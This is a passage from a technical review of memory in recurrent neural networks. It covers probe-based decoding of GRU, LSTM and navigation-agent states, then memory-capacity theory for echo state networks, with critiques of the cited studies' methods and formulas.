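Relative to step 10, the retained fraction for initial position is 0.58 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 99, so its half-life is between 40 and 89 steps. Linear interpolation between the two measurements gives about 49 steps, but three points are too few to determine the shape of the curve. For starting speed, the retained fraction is still 0.56 at step 99, so its half-life is longer than 89 steps.

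Mammen and colleagues attribute the falling scores to the GRU gradually forgetting the start of the manoeuvre. This is the natural explanation for initial position. The score for acceleration during the lane change shows a similar decline later, from a peak at step 50 to almost nothing by step 99. A half-life for such a quantity should start at the end of the event, because before then a probe can only predict it.

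#### Scores that need no memory

The final position has an R² of 0.475 at step 10. The car won't reach that position for another 89 steps, so this cannot be memory, and the probe is making a forecast. The first steps of a manoeuvre partly indicate where it will end, perhaps because the car has started to drift sideways or because some starting positions go with particular manoeuvres.

The perfect score at step 99 isn't evidence of memory either. If the steps are numbered from 0, step 99 is the last one, and the current input includes the final position. If they are numbered from 1, the car has one step left and will hardly move. Either way, a state that just copied its latest input would score about 1.000, and a network with random weights might do nearly as well.

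A linear probe may be able to predict the starting speed from the state at step 99 even if the state holds no memory of the start, because a car that enters a manoeuvre fast usually leaves it fast. If the starting and final speeds have a correlation of $r$, a probe that reads the final speed from the state can use it to predict the starting speed with an R² of $r^2$. A correlation of about 0.74 would account for the whole score of 0.554. Mammen and colleagues do not give the correlation, but a probe can already predict the final speed from the state at step 10 with an R² of 0.793, so the two speeds are probably closely related.

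The table therefore doesn't show that the GRU retains information about speed for longer than position. A lane change alters a car's lateral position but may barely change its speed. To isolate memory, researchers could fit a second probe to the current input alone and measure how much adding the hidden state improves its score.

#### The comparison with principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses each complete manoeuvre into a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variance as possible. Mammen and colleagues' protocol keeps as many sums as the model's state has components, here 32. At step 99, the GRU's state and the PCA sums score equally on the final position and final speed, but on the initial position the GRU scores only 0.131, compared with 0.996 for PCA.

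They expected this result, because the analysis takes in the whole manoeuvre at once, while the GRU has to carry the beginning forward. The comparison is even less equal at step 50, when the GRU has received only half of the manoeuvre. The baseline still shows that 32 numbers can hold both where the car began and where it ended, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why the GRU lost the initial position. More likely, a network that generates a manoeuvre step by step has little use for the initial position once the car has moved.

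#### Do the speed scores fit together?

At step 99, speed change has an R² of 0.948, while starting speed has an R² of only 0.554. The score for speed change looks like the best evidence of memory in the table, because speed change depends on the starting speed. But if the final speed can be decoded exactly from the state and the starting speed only poorly, it is odd that the difference between them can be decoded so well.

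The scores can be compared if the probes are linear. With the same data and the same penalty, ridge regression predicts the difference of two targets as the difference of its two predictions. The same then holds for the errors:

$$e_{\text{change}} = e_{\text{final}} - e_{\text{start}}$$

At step 99 the error for the final speed is practically zero, so the errors for speed change and starting speed must have the same variance. Since $1 - R^2$ is the error's share of the target's variance,

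$$(1 - 0.948)\,\text{Var}(\text{change}) \approx (1 - 0.554)\,\text{Var}(\text{start})$$

and the variance of speed change would have to be 0.446 / 0.052, or about 8.6, times that of starting speed. Rounding in the published scores could move this ratio to anywhere between about 6.5 and 11.5. With a ratio of 8.6, the scores at step 10 also imply that the final speed has more than ten times the variance of the starting speed. The cars would all have to set off at fairly similar speeds and end up at very different ones, which seems unlikely for a lane change on a motorway.

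The paper's appendix defines speed change as final speed minus starting speed, as the calculation assumes, so the problem remains. But Mammen and colleagues define the final speed as the starting speed plus, for each of three phases, the fitted acceleration times the phase's duration, and they report that these fits follow the measured speeds poorly. It would be surprising if a late state matched such a reconstructed value with an R² of 1.000. Perhaps the table uses the last measured speed instead.

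The ratio of 8.6 depends on the speed change being equal to the difference between the two speeds. The two would not be equal if the speed change were still calculated from the fitted accelerations. The principal components make that unlikely because they also reach 1.000 for speed change, which is easy for a difference between two measured speeds but hard for a sum over phases whose boundaries vary from one manoeuvre to the next.

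As another check, linear probes on the paper's main model, a variational autoencoder, score 0.941 for starting speed, 0.951 for final speed and 0.756 for speed change, which limits the variance ratio to at most about 2.9. But the two experiments may not use the same data. A single principal component explains 0.647 of the variance of the mean lateral speed in the autoencoder experiment, whereas all the components together explain 0.013 in the GRU experiment. The principal-component baseline does not depend on the network, so either the manoeuvres or the way of computing the quantity must differ between the experiments.

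The GRU scores may come from nonlinear probes, which need not give errors that add up when trained separately for each target. The paper does not state whether it used its linear or nonlinear probe for these scores. It is also possible that the speeds in the GRU's data are distributed in this unusual way, or that some of the scores are wrong.

The score of 0.131 at step 99 is stronger evidence that the initial position is gone if the probe was nonlinear, since a linear probe could miss a position stored in a nonlinear form. With either probe, the direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact scores. Mammen and colleagues call the results of these lightly trained models illustrative. Depending on the type of manoeuvre, only 0.6% to 55.8% of those the GRU generates stay within the paper's limits on vehicle dynamics, compared with 74.9% to 99.5% of the recorded ones.

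### Memory signatures

Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, applied lag decoding to LSTMs and GRUs that read text one character at a time and predict the next. They trained some of these networks on Shakespeare and others on Wall Street Journal articles. For every layer and lag, they then trained a separate decoder to identify the character read that many steps earlier. They call the resulting table of accuracies, by lag and character, a memory signature, which amounts to one retention curve per character.

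Recall fell steadily with lag, at different rates for different characters. In the Shakespeare GRU, recall of a character had little to do with how well the network predicted it. The network was fairly poor at predicting "q", but "q" remained comparatively easy to decode afterwards. It predicted "y" with high accuracy but retained little information about it. Koppula and colleagues found similar mismatches in their other models.

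Predicting a letter and remembering it are different tasks. A "q" is rare and hard to predict, but once it has appeared, it narrows down what can follow. A "y" often ends a word and may matter little after the next space. A network trained to predict the next character has a reason to remember a character that helps it predict later ones, however hard that character was to predict.

Redundancy in text complicates the interpretation of every such curve. If a state encodes only the last two characters, "h" and "e", a decoder can still guess, often correctly, that a "t" came before them. The accuracy at lag 3 then includes some inference from lags 1 and 2. A decoder given only the later characters, and not the network's state, would show how much can be inferred this way. Koppula and colleagues came close to this test when they compared a GRU with a 5-gram model, which predicts each character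 from the few before it. They found large differences in which letters the two models recalled, but they didn't measure how much a decoder can infer from the later characters.

When Koppula and colleagues increased the state from 80 to 640 units, recall rose markedly and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by 15%. GRUs recalled slightly less than LSTMs of the same size, possibly because GRUs have fewer parameters.

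In a language model with four layers, recall of earlier characters was best in the layer closest to the input and declined with depth. The deeper layers had either discarded the characters or encoded them in a way that is harder to decode. To test the second possibility, Koppula and colleagues doubled the depth of the decoders for the third and fourth layers, and recall improved by less than 5%. The deeper layers had therefore probably discarded much of the information, although an even stronger decoder might find more. In the part of a speech recogniser that processes the audio, however, the last layer gave much better recall of earlier letters than the first.

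The best of these decoders generally had at least as many parameters as the recurrent layer and its input weights combined. The curves are therefore weak evidence of how easily the network's own, much simpler output layer could extract the same information.

A signature can also help identify the text a network was trained on. Koppula and colleagues further trained a Shakespeare-trained LSTM on 5% of the newspaper text. Its perplexity on newspaper text fell from 6.79 to 4.11, compared with 3.44 for an LSTM trained on the newspaper from the start. Its signature came to resemble that of the newspaper model, with the same weak recall of letters such as "k", "l" and "m". What a network retains therefore depends on its training text as well as its architecture, and a fairly small amount of new text was enough to change it.

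### Agents that navigate without vision

Past inputs are the obvious thing to decode from a text model, but an agent that moves through a building could keep something more useful, such as a map. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained LSTM agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents have no camera or touch sensor. At every step they receive the coordinates of the goal and their own position and heading, all relative to where they started. They can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop, and have at most 2,000 steps.

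In houses they had never entered, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. They bumped into walls and followed them, so their routes were far from the shortest. They scored 62.9% on a measure that gives 100% for always taking the shortest route.

An agent needs memory to detect a collision, because it must compare its new position with the previous one, which is no longer in the input. A linear probe on the LSTM's hidden and cell states identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had led to a collision, and ten of the 3,072 components were enough for 96%.

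#### Decoded maps

To look for a map in the agent's final state, Wijmans and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict the floor plan from that state, marking each spot as free or blocked. They scored only places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, dividing the overlap between the predicted and true areas by their combined area. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the states of an untrained agent moved along the same paths.

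The drawings include places the agent never visited. When it had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. That second wall may not be in the agent's state, because the decoder saw many floor plans during training and can fill in what houses usually look like. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder needs such knowledge to draw the unseen parts. But the decoder for the untrained agent could learn the same regularities, so the 20-point gap must come from something the trained agent's state provides.

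For agents with a depth camera, the untrained agent's states scored slightly higher than the trained agent's on overlap (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained agent's scored higher on a measure that weights free and blocked space equally (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suggest that agents learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution. A depth camera may provide one, since the agent can see a doorway instead of having to remember it.

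#### Past positions and forgotten detours

They also trained decoders to predict where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, relative to its current position. At 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, and the average error as a fraction of the distance between the two positions was 0.55. Decoders given a state from a different trajectory had errors of 3.2 metres and 1.0 on the same two measures.

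Some of the accuracy in decoding past positions could come from the continuity of the path, since these agents rarely move in random zigzags. Wijmans and colleagues also trained decoders for future positions, which cannot rely on memory. These decoders beat chance at 10 steps ahead, but over longer horizons they were no better than chance when error was measured in metres and worse than chance in relative error. Continuity alone would help about equally in both directions, so the better decoding of past positions is evidence that the state contains some information about the route.

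This evidence is weaker than it looks. The agent receives its position relative to the start at every step, so its current input already indicates the direction it came from. A decoder that places the past position somewhere between the start and the current position would often be roughly right. The baseline uses states from a different trajectory, which carry the wrong current position, so it is too easy to beat. A decoder trained on the current input alone would be a stricter baseline.

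The same problem affects the paper's most interesting claim, that the agents forget their detours. The researchers went through 216 episodes and marked by hand the excursions, in which the agent went off in a rough loop and came back. Excursions occurred in 62% of the episodes and lasted 101 steps on average. Positions on an excursion were harder to decode than positions elsewhere on the path. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent's memory keeps only what matters for reaching the goal.

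That may be true, but a decoder with no access to the route would produce a similar pattern. If it guesses a point between the start and the current position, it will do well on the direct parts of the path and badly on the detours. To show selective forgetting, decoding from the hidden state would have to improve on these guesses by less for detours than for the rest of the path.

Wijmans and colleagues also tested what an agent's state holds by copying its final state into a second agent, which they had trained to start with such a state, and sending the second agent over the same route. It scored 85.0% for efficiency, 22 points more than the first agent. Second agents that started with an empty state or with the state of an untrained agent are a fairer comparison, and the gain over them was 13 points. The state therefore holds information about the house that another network can use to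 find a shorter route.

The second agents also left out most of the first agent's detours. Wijmans and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since an agent cannot repeat a detour that is missing from the state. Remembering would explain it equally well, since an agent that knows a passage is a dead end has good reason not to enter it.

#### Limiting the memory

Finally, Wijmans and colleagues measured how much history the agents need, without decoding anything. At each step they reset the LSTM's state to zero, fed it only the last $k$ observations, and let it choose the next action. With $k = 1$ the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

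This doesn't mean that a particular observation stays in the state for 1,000 steps. In training, the network started from zero only at the beginning of an episode. In this test it starts from zero in the middle of one, so it may behave differently, and some of the failures at small $k$ could come from this mismatch. Wijmans and colleagues therefore also trained agents with a fixed memory limit from the outset. These agents did better than the original agents did under the same limit. At 256 steps, the longest limit the researchers could feasibly train, they still did worse than agents with unlimited memory, so information from more than 256 steps back does help the agents navigate.

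## What theory says a state can retain

Wijmans and colleagues set limits on their agents' memory by hand, but the size of a network's state also limits its memory, and mathematicians can calculate this limit for simple networks. Most of this theory concerns echo state networks, whose recurrent and input weights are random and never change. Engineers train only the output layer, which computes weighted sums of the state's components and is therefore effectively a linear probe.

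### Memory capacity

In 2001, Herbert Jaeger proposed feeding such a network independent random numbers and measuring how well a linear probe can reconstruct each of them later. With inputs of mean zero, the score at lag $k$ is

$$\text{MC}_k = 1 - \frac{\min_w E\left[(x_{t-k} - w \cdot h_t)^2\right]}{\text{Var}(x_t)}$$

which is the R² of the best possible linear probe for the input $k$ steps back. The memory capacity is the sum of these scores over all lags:

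$$\text{MC} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \text{MC}_k$$

The inputs are independent, so the newer ones carry no information about the older ones. The state must therefore have retained anything the probe recovers about an older input.

Authors differ on whether to count lag 0, the input the network has just received. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, count it, while others start at lag 1. A single unit that copies its current input and forgets it at the next step has a capacity of 1 if lag 0 is included and 0 if it is not, so a published total is hard to interpret without its starting lag. The totals below include lag 0.

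For independent inputs, the capacity of a network with $N$ units cannot exceed $N$. To see why, replace the state's components with weighted sums of them, $u_1, \dots, u_N$, that are uncorrelated with each other and have variance 1. A linear probe can undo this change, so its scores stay the same. Because the new components are uncorrelated, R² is just the sum of their squared correlations with the target, and the total over all lags is

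$$\text{MC} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \text{corr}(u_i, x_{t-k})^2 \le N$$

The inner sum is over a single component. Independent inputs explain separate shares of that component's variance, so the shares add up to at most 1. With $N$ components, the total is at most $N$.

### Length and precision

The smallest linear network has one unit:

$$h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t$$

Let $a$ lie between −1 and 1, and let the inputs have variance 1. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

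$$h_t = x_t + a x_{t-1} + a^2 x_{t-2} + \dots$$

The variance of the state is $1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots = 1/(1-a^2)$, and its covariance with the input $k$ steps back is $a^k$. With one unit, R² is the squared covariance divided by the two variances:

$$\text{MC}_k = (1 - a^2)\,a^{2k}$$

This sums to 1 over all lags for every value of $a$. The table shows the scores for a unit that forgets quickly, a unit that forgets slowly, and a network with one of each.

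| Lag | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 0.9$ | Both units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.190 | 0.798 |
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.154 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.066 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| All lags | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The slow unit still has a trace of the input from ten steps ago, when the fast unit has almost none. But the slow unit's memory is imprecise, because it mixes all the inputs it has kept into one number. Even the most recent input can be recovered from it with an R² of only 0.19.

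With both units, the probe scores higher at lag 5 than the sum of the scores from each unit alone. It can use the fast unit to estimate the most recent inputs and subtract their contribution from the slow unit, which leaves a clearer trace of the older inputs.

A delay line avoids the mixing altogether. Its first unit copies the input, and each of the others copies its neighbour's previous value. With $N$ units, R² is 1 at lags 0 to $N-1$ and 0 from lag $N$ onwards. (The worked example in Ballarin and colleagues' paper also counts lag $N$ as perfect, which would break the bound.)

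Networks with the same capacity can have very different retention curves. If the last unit of a delay line feeds back into the first, and every connection multiplies the signal by $\rho < 1$, the line becomes a ring. For a ring of $N$ units, Ballarin and colleagues give an R² of $1 - \rho^{2N}$ at each of the first $N$ lags, multiplied by $\rho^{2N}$ for each further round of $N$ lags. A ring of 100 units has a capacity of 100 whether $\rho$ is 0.9 or 0.999. With $\rho = 0.9$, R² is almost exactly 1 at each of the first 100 lags, as in the delay line. With $\rho = 0.999$, it is about 0.18 at each of the first 100 lags and about 0.15 at each of the next 100, and it keeps falling over many more rounds.

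### Why almost all linear networks have full capacity

In a larger linear network, with a matrix $A$ of recurrent weights and a vector $c$ of input weights, the update is

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + c\,x_t$$

A new input changes the state along the direction $c$. One step later its trace lies along $Ac$, then along $A^2c$, and so on. Engineers collect the first $N$ of these directions in the controllability matrix:

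$$K = \left(c \;\; Ac \;\; A^2c \;\; \dots \;\; A^{N-1}c\right)$$

The rank of a linear network's controllability matrix is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. Jaeger showed that, for independent inputs, a linear network with $N$ neurons has memory capacity $N$ if and only if this rank is $N$. Researchers long assumed without proof that the capacity equals the rank, whatever the rank is. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020) proved this in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks*.

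The argument for the upper bound also explains this equality. If the rank is $r$, the state stays in an $r$-dimensional space, so it has only $r$ uncorrelated components. In a linear network, each component is a weighted sum of only past inputs, so the inputs explain all of its variance and it contributes exactly 1. For example, two units that both have $a = 0.9$ and the same input always hold the same number, so the rank is 1 and the second unit adds nothing. If one of them has $a = 0.5$ instead, the rank is 2.

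Exact duplicates like this almost never arise by chance. Ballarin and colleagues explain that the rank is $N$ with probability 1 if the weights come from independent continuous distributions. They also prove that, in a network with distinct eigenvalues and full rank, the input weights have no effect on the score at any lag. The recurrent weights still determine the shape of the curve, as the two rings show. The total is $N$ for practically every random linear network, so we cannot use it to tell which design remembers better.

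### Why published estimates disagree with the theorem

Many studies have nevertheless reported linear capacities far from $N$ and recommended designs that seemed to increase them. Ballarin and colleagues attribute such results to estimation errors, one of which makes the total too high and another too low. One of the papers they criticise argued in 2020 that sparse connections maximise memory.

The overestimate comes from finite data. A regression with 100 predictors fits some of the variation in any target by chance. With 10,000 samples, its R² on the data used for fitting averages about 100/10,000, or 0.01, even if the target is pure noise. Summed over 1,000 lags, this adds about 10 to a capacity whose true maximum is 100.

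Ballarin and colleagues derive a bias of $N/(T-k)$ at lag $k$ for a network of $N$ units and $T$ samples, plus a term that vanishes at long lags. They simulated a network of 100 units with between 1,000 and 10,000 samples and summed over lags up to 500. By their formula, chance alone adds about 69 to the total with 1,000 samples and about 5 with 10,000.

The problem remains with held-out data, because a useless probe scores slightly below zero on them. In the example with 100 predictors, the average would be about −0.01 per lag, or −10 over 1,000 lags. Setting the negative scores to zero would push the total back up. A researcher can reduce the error by subtracting the score obtained from the same states for an unrelated random sequence, or by choosing the maximum lag in advance.

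The underestimate affects researchers who calculate the capacity from the weights instead of simulating the network. The exact formula is

$$\text{MC}_k = c^\top (A^\top)^k\, G^{-1} A^k c, \qquad G = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} A^j c\, c^\top (A^\top)^j$$

where $G$ is the covariance matrix of the state for inputs of variance 1. The computer has to invert $G$, and for most random networks this goes wrong. Multiplying by $A$ again and again turns the traces of old inputs towards the few directions that decay most slowly, so each further trace adds less and less that is new. In networks of 100 units, Ballarin and colleagues found that the new part shrank faster than exponentially when the weights were Gaussian, uniform or sparse. It shrank at only about the ordinary rate of decay when the recurrent matrix was a scaled rotation.

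Variances are squares, which makes this worse. If one direction of the state is a billion times smaller than the largest, its variance is $10^{-18}$ of the largest variance. Double-precision arithmetic has a relative precision of about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, so that variance is indistinguishable from zero and a unit of theoretical capacity is lost. Rotations and rings are much less affected, which probably explains why some studies found that they remember more.

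#### A remedy that avoids the inversion

Ballarin and colleagues' remedy avoids calculating $G^{-1}$. They extend the controllability matrix to $m$ columns, one per lag, and factorise it by singular value decomposition:

$$K_m = U \Sigma W^\top$$

The troublesome small numbers are all in the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$. Substituting the factorisation into the formula for $\text{MC}_k$ cancels both $U$ and $\Sigma$, so the score for each lag is the matching diagonal entry of $WW^\top$. The resulting curves added up to full capacity, but some rose again at longer lags, which Jaeger had proved impossible. Evidently, errors in the factorisation remained. Since the input weights do not affect the true curve, Ballarin and colleagues repeated the calculation with 1,000 random sets of input weights and averaged the results, which produced curves that fell steadily. For networks with well-behaved recurrent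 matrices, the old formula and both new methods all recovered full capacity.

The agreement of the totals with the theorem is weaker evidence than it looks, because the $N$ columns of $W$ each have length 1 and the diagonal entries of $WW^\top$ therefore add up to $N$ whatever the columns contain. The method would give a total of 2 even for the two identical units above, whose true capacity is 1. To prevent this, the researcher would have to choose a threshold and discard singular values below it. The method is useful for finding the shape of the curve if the network has full rank.

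Ballarin and colleagues call the gap between the theorem and the published estimates purely numerical. This is right for a network that calculates with unlimited precision, but a network running on a computer also rounds its state at every step, usually to about 7 or 16 significant digits. If the trace of an old input is smaller than the rounding error, the recorded state no longer contains it. The running network may therefore lack some of the missing capacity too, although inverting $G$ is a poor way to measure how much.

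### Memory in a noisy network

Rounding acts like a very small amount of noise. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky analysed the effect of noise in *Memory Traces in Dynamical Systems* (2008), for networks that receive fresh random noise in every unit at every step. Their measure, the Fisher memory curve, is based on Fisher information, which is large if a small change in a past input noticeably changes the probability distribution of the current state. For a linear network with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it is

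$$F_k = c^\top (A^\top)^k R^{-1} A^k c, \qquad R = \sigma^2 \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} A^j (A^\top)^j$$

Here $A^k c$ is the effect that an input of size 1 has on the state $k$ steps later, and $R$ is the covariance of the noise accumulated in the state. $F_k$ is therefore a signal-to-noise ratio for the input $k$ steps back. The formula assumes that all other inputs are known, so they do not interfere as they do in the memory capacity, and it does not depend on how the inputs are distributed.

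The results are easiest to compare if the noise has variance 1 and the squared input weights add up to 1. Ganguli and colleagues found that the total over all lags then depends strongly on the type of network. In a normal network, where $AA^\top = A^\top A$, the total is exactly 1, however many units there are. Symmetric networks, scaled rotations and the ring are all normal. Such a network behaves like a set of separate units, each with its own rate of decay $\lambda_i$ and input weight $c_i$, and each unit contributes

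$$|c_i|^2\,(1 - |\lambda_i|^2)\,|\lambda_i|^{2k}$$

This is the one-unit formula again, and it sums to $|c_i|^2$. The total for the whole network is the sum of the squared input weights, which is 1. The ring of 100 units therefore has a memory capacity of 100 without noise and a total Fisher memory of 1.

Networks that are not normal can do better, but never better than $N$. The delay line is one of them. Suppose that each of its connections multiplies the signal by $g$. The noise at a given unit comes only from that unit and those before it, and the formula becomes

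$$F_k = \frac{g^{2k}}{1 + g^2 + g^4 + \dots + g^{2k}}$$

With $g = 1$, this is $1/(k+1)$, and the total for 100 units is only about 5.2. With $g = 2$, the total is about 75, because the network amplifies each signal before much new noise can reach it. As $g$ grows further, the total approaches 100.

With $g = 2$, however, a signal grows by a factor of $2^{99}$ on its way down the line, which is too large for a unit with a limited range, such as a tanh unit, to represent. Ganguli and colleagues showed that the total for saturating networks grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. A network can come close to this limit by spreading the signal over more units at each stage instead of making single units more active. If stage 1 has one unit, stage 2 has two and so on, $L$ stages need about $L^2/2$ units, so the number of stages grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$.

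The total depends on the noise variance, so a total of 1 does not mean that the network remembers one input. If the noise variance is 0.0001 instead of 1, every $F_k$ is 10,000 times larger, and many inputs may be readable. In normal networks, adding units does not increase the total as long as the overall strength of the input weights stays the same.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They find that the information a network with rotation-like recurrent weights can store about an endless stream of inputs grows in proportion to its size, provided that its rate of forgetting suits its size and noise. The two results are compatible because each unit in Frady and colleagues' networks has a random input weight of a fixed typical size, so the total strength of the input grows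 with the number of units.

Old inputs interfere with newer ones, so there is a best rate of forgetting. A network that forgets too quickly loses inputs it could have kept, while one that forgets too slowly mixes so many inputs together that none is easy to read. Frady and colleagues also compared networks that forget because their recurrent weights shrink the state with networks that forget because their units saturate. The two kinds behaved very similarly once their forgetting times matched.

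### Nonlinear functions of past inputs

Saturation can reduce memory capacity even without noise. For example, if a single unit has no recurrent connection and outputs only the sign of its Gaussian input, its output has a correlation of about 0.80 with the current input. R² is therefore 0.64 at lag 0 and 0 at all other lags. This gives a total capacity of 0.64, even though the output depends only on the input.

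*Information Processing Capacity of Dynamical Systems* (Dambre, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2012) accounts for the missing part. The researchers asked how well a linear probe can reconstruct both the past inputs and functions of them, such as the square of the previous input or the product of the last two inputs. They chose a complete set of mutually uncorrelated functions, so the earlier argument for the upper bound applies to them as it did to the inputs. Each uncorrelated component of the state divides its variance among these functions, so their scores cannot add up to more than $N$.

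The total is exactly $N$ if the state depends only on past inputs, their influence fades gradually, and no component of the state is a weighted sum of the others. For the sign unit, the probe scores 0.64 on the input itself and about 0.11 on a cubic function of it, and higher odd powers make up the rest. If a network of 100 such components has a memory capacity of 30, the other 70 is capacity for nonlinear functions of past inputs. A retention curve for the inputs, like those of the trained text models above, cannot show this nonlinear part.

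Linear memory and nonlinear computation therefore compete for the same components. A low memory capacity may mean that the network is computing nonlinear functions of its inputs instead of storing them. Measuring the full sum is harder than measuring memory, because there are infinitely many possible functions and chance adds about $N/T$ to the score of each. Researchers therefore need to count scores below a cutoff as zero.

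#### The effect of input scale

Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, showed that changing only the size of the inputs can change the same network's capacity from $N$ to 1. Each input is $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability, and the units use an idealised version of tanh that is exactly linear near zero and exactly −1 or 1 far from it. When the inputs are small enough, every unit stays in its linear range, and the capacity is $N$ for almost all random weights. When they are large enough, the sign of the newest input alone determines whether each unit goes to −1 or 1, and the capacity is 1.

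The proof gives explicit limits. Suppose 100 units all have an input weight of 1, the recurrent matrix multiplies a state's norm by at most 0.9, and the units are linear up to 0.1 and constant beyond 3. The capacity is then 100 for $\sigma$ below 0.001 and 1 for $\sigma$ above 12. The theorem does not cover values in between. In simulations, the capacity of every type of network eventually fell to 1 as the inputs grew.

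Including Dambre and colleagues' nonlinear functions does not restore the lost capacity. All units in the saturated network switch together, so the state has only one independent component, and the capacities for all functions, linear and nonlinear, sum to just 1.

Ballarin and colleagues also state that the capacity of any such network, linear or nonlinear, is at least 1 for independent inputs. A steep tanh unit with Gaussian inputs is a counterexample, because it behaves almost like the sign unit. This doesn't affect their theorem, because it uses inputs with only two values.

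They conclude that memory capacity "has no practical value". It does look unsuitable for ranking architectures, because the total is nearly always $N$ in linear networks and depends on the scale of the inputs in nonlinear ones. But the conclusion goes too far when applied to the scores at individual lags. A researcher studying one trained network on its usual inputs wants to know what it retains at that scale, and the retention curve still shows how the probe's score falls with lag.

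### Sparse inputs

The bound of $N$ assumes independent inputs and a linear probe. Real inputs have structure, and a decoder that uses it can recover more from the same state. *Short Term Memory Capacity in Networks via the Restricted Isometry Property* (Charles, Yap and Rozell, 2013) studies sequences of $L$ numbers that are sparse, meaning that only $K$ of the numbers are nonzero, directly or after a suitable change of basis. The state of a linear network with $N$ units gives only $N$ equations for the $L$ unknown inputs, so many sequences fit it. Of these, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which favours zeros for the same reason as the absolute term in the elastic net.

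Charles and colleagues proved that this works with high probability, for a network with a random rotation as its recurrent matrix and suitable input weights, if

$$N \ge C\,\frac{K}{\delta^2}\,\mu^2 \log^4(L)\,\log(1/\eta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the allowed probability of failure, $\delta$ sets how far the network may distort the distances between sparse sequences, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the network. The number of units must grow in proportion to the number of nonzero values, but only slowly with the length of the sequence, so a network can recover sparse sequences much longer than its number of units.

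The factor $\mu$ is small for isolated spikes and about $\sqrt{L}$ for sequences made of a few sine waves. For the sine waves, the network again needs at least as many units as there are inputs. Each direction in a rotating network responds to one frequency, and a few random frequencies can easily miss those in the input.

The theorem is more useful for describing scaling than for assessing a particular network. For a sequence of 1,000 inputs, $\log^4(L)$ is about 2,300. Unless $C$ is small, the condition therefore requires more units than there are inputs, even if only one input is nonzero, so the advantage is guaranteed only for very long sequences.

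In *Distributed Sequence Memory of Multidimensional Inputs in Recurrent Networks*, Charles, Yin and Rozell (2016) extended the analysis to networks with several input streams. The streams may be sparse, or they may all be mixtures of a few underlying signals, as when neighbouring pixels in a video tend to change together. The number of units needed again grows in proportion to the independent information in the streams, and only slowly with their total size. In both papers, the decoder has to exploit the structure of the inputs. A linear probe does not search for sparse solutions, so its retention curve can fall well before the state loses the information.

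### Correlated inputs and prediction

When successive inputs resemble each other, the memory capacity can exceed the number of units, even with a linear probe. Marzen (2017), in *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks*, worked this out for a single linear unit. In one of her examples, the correlation between two inputs $k$ steps apart is $e^{-0.1k}$, so neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.90. Besides memory capacity, she calculated predictive capacity, which is the sum of the R² scores for all future inputs. (Her sum for memory starts at lag 1, but only because her state does not yet include the current input. It covers the same inputs as a sum from lag 0 here.)

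The table applies her formulas to several values of the recurrent weight $a$.

| Recurrent weight | Memory capacity | Predictive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| approaching 1 | 20.0 | 0 |

With $a = 0$, the unit holds only its latest input. Its memory capacity is still 5.5, because the inputs are correlated and a probe can estimate the earlier ones from the latest. For correlated inputs, then, memory capacity does not separate what the state has retained from what a probe can infer. The bounds that Gonon and colleagues derived for such inputs accordingly depend on both the correlations and the number of units.

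The capacity of 20 is misleading in another way. As $a$ approaches 1, the state becomes an average over an ever longer past, and the R² for each single input approaches zero. At $a = 0.999$ it is below 0.04 at every lag. The total is high only because the unit holds a faint trace of a very large number of inputs. (Marzen prints the limit as $\coth(e^{\alpha/2})$, where $\alpha$ is the rate of decay, 0.1 in this example. Her own formula gives $\coth(\alpha/2)$, which is the 20.0 in the table.)

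Such an average is useless for prediction. In this example, the latest input contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future linearly, so mixing in older inputs only obscures it. The weight that maximises memory capacity therefore minimises predictive capacity.

In Marzen's other main example, remembering some of the past improves prediction. The example adds a component whose correlations fade much faster. This makes the latest input a less reliable guide to the slow component, so some averaging over earlier inputs helps. Predictive capacity is highest at a recurrent weight of about 0.8, while memory capacity still peaks as the weight approaches 1.

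Memory capacity in linear networks keeps growing with the number of units, but predictive capacity has a ceiling set by the input, because even the best linear forecast from the complete past has some error. In the second example the ceiling is 1.652, and a single unit with the right weight reaches about 1.65. Random linear networks needed about five units to reach that level reliably.

Marzen also tested random tanh networks on an input whose correlation changes sign and halves in size at every step. Even with ten units, the networks predicted it less well than one linear unit that kept only the latest input.

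## Measuring memory without a probe: gradients, perturbations and tasks

A probe needs labelled targets, and its score depends partly on the probe itself. Researchers can also study a network's memory without a probe by calculating how strongly the current state depends on an earlier input, changing that input and measuring the effect, or training the network on a task it can solve only by remembering.

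### The state gradient

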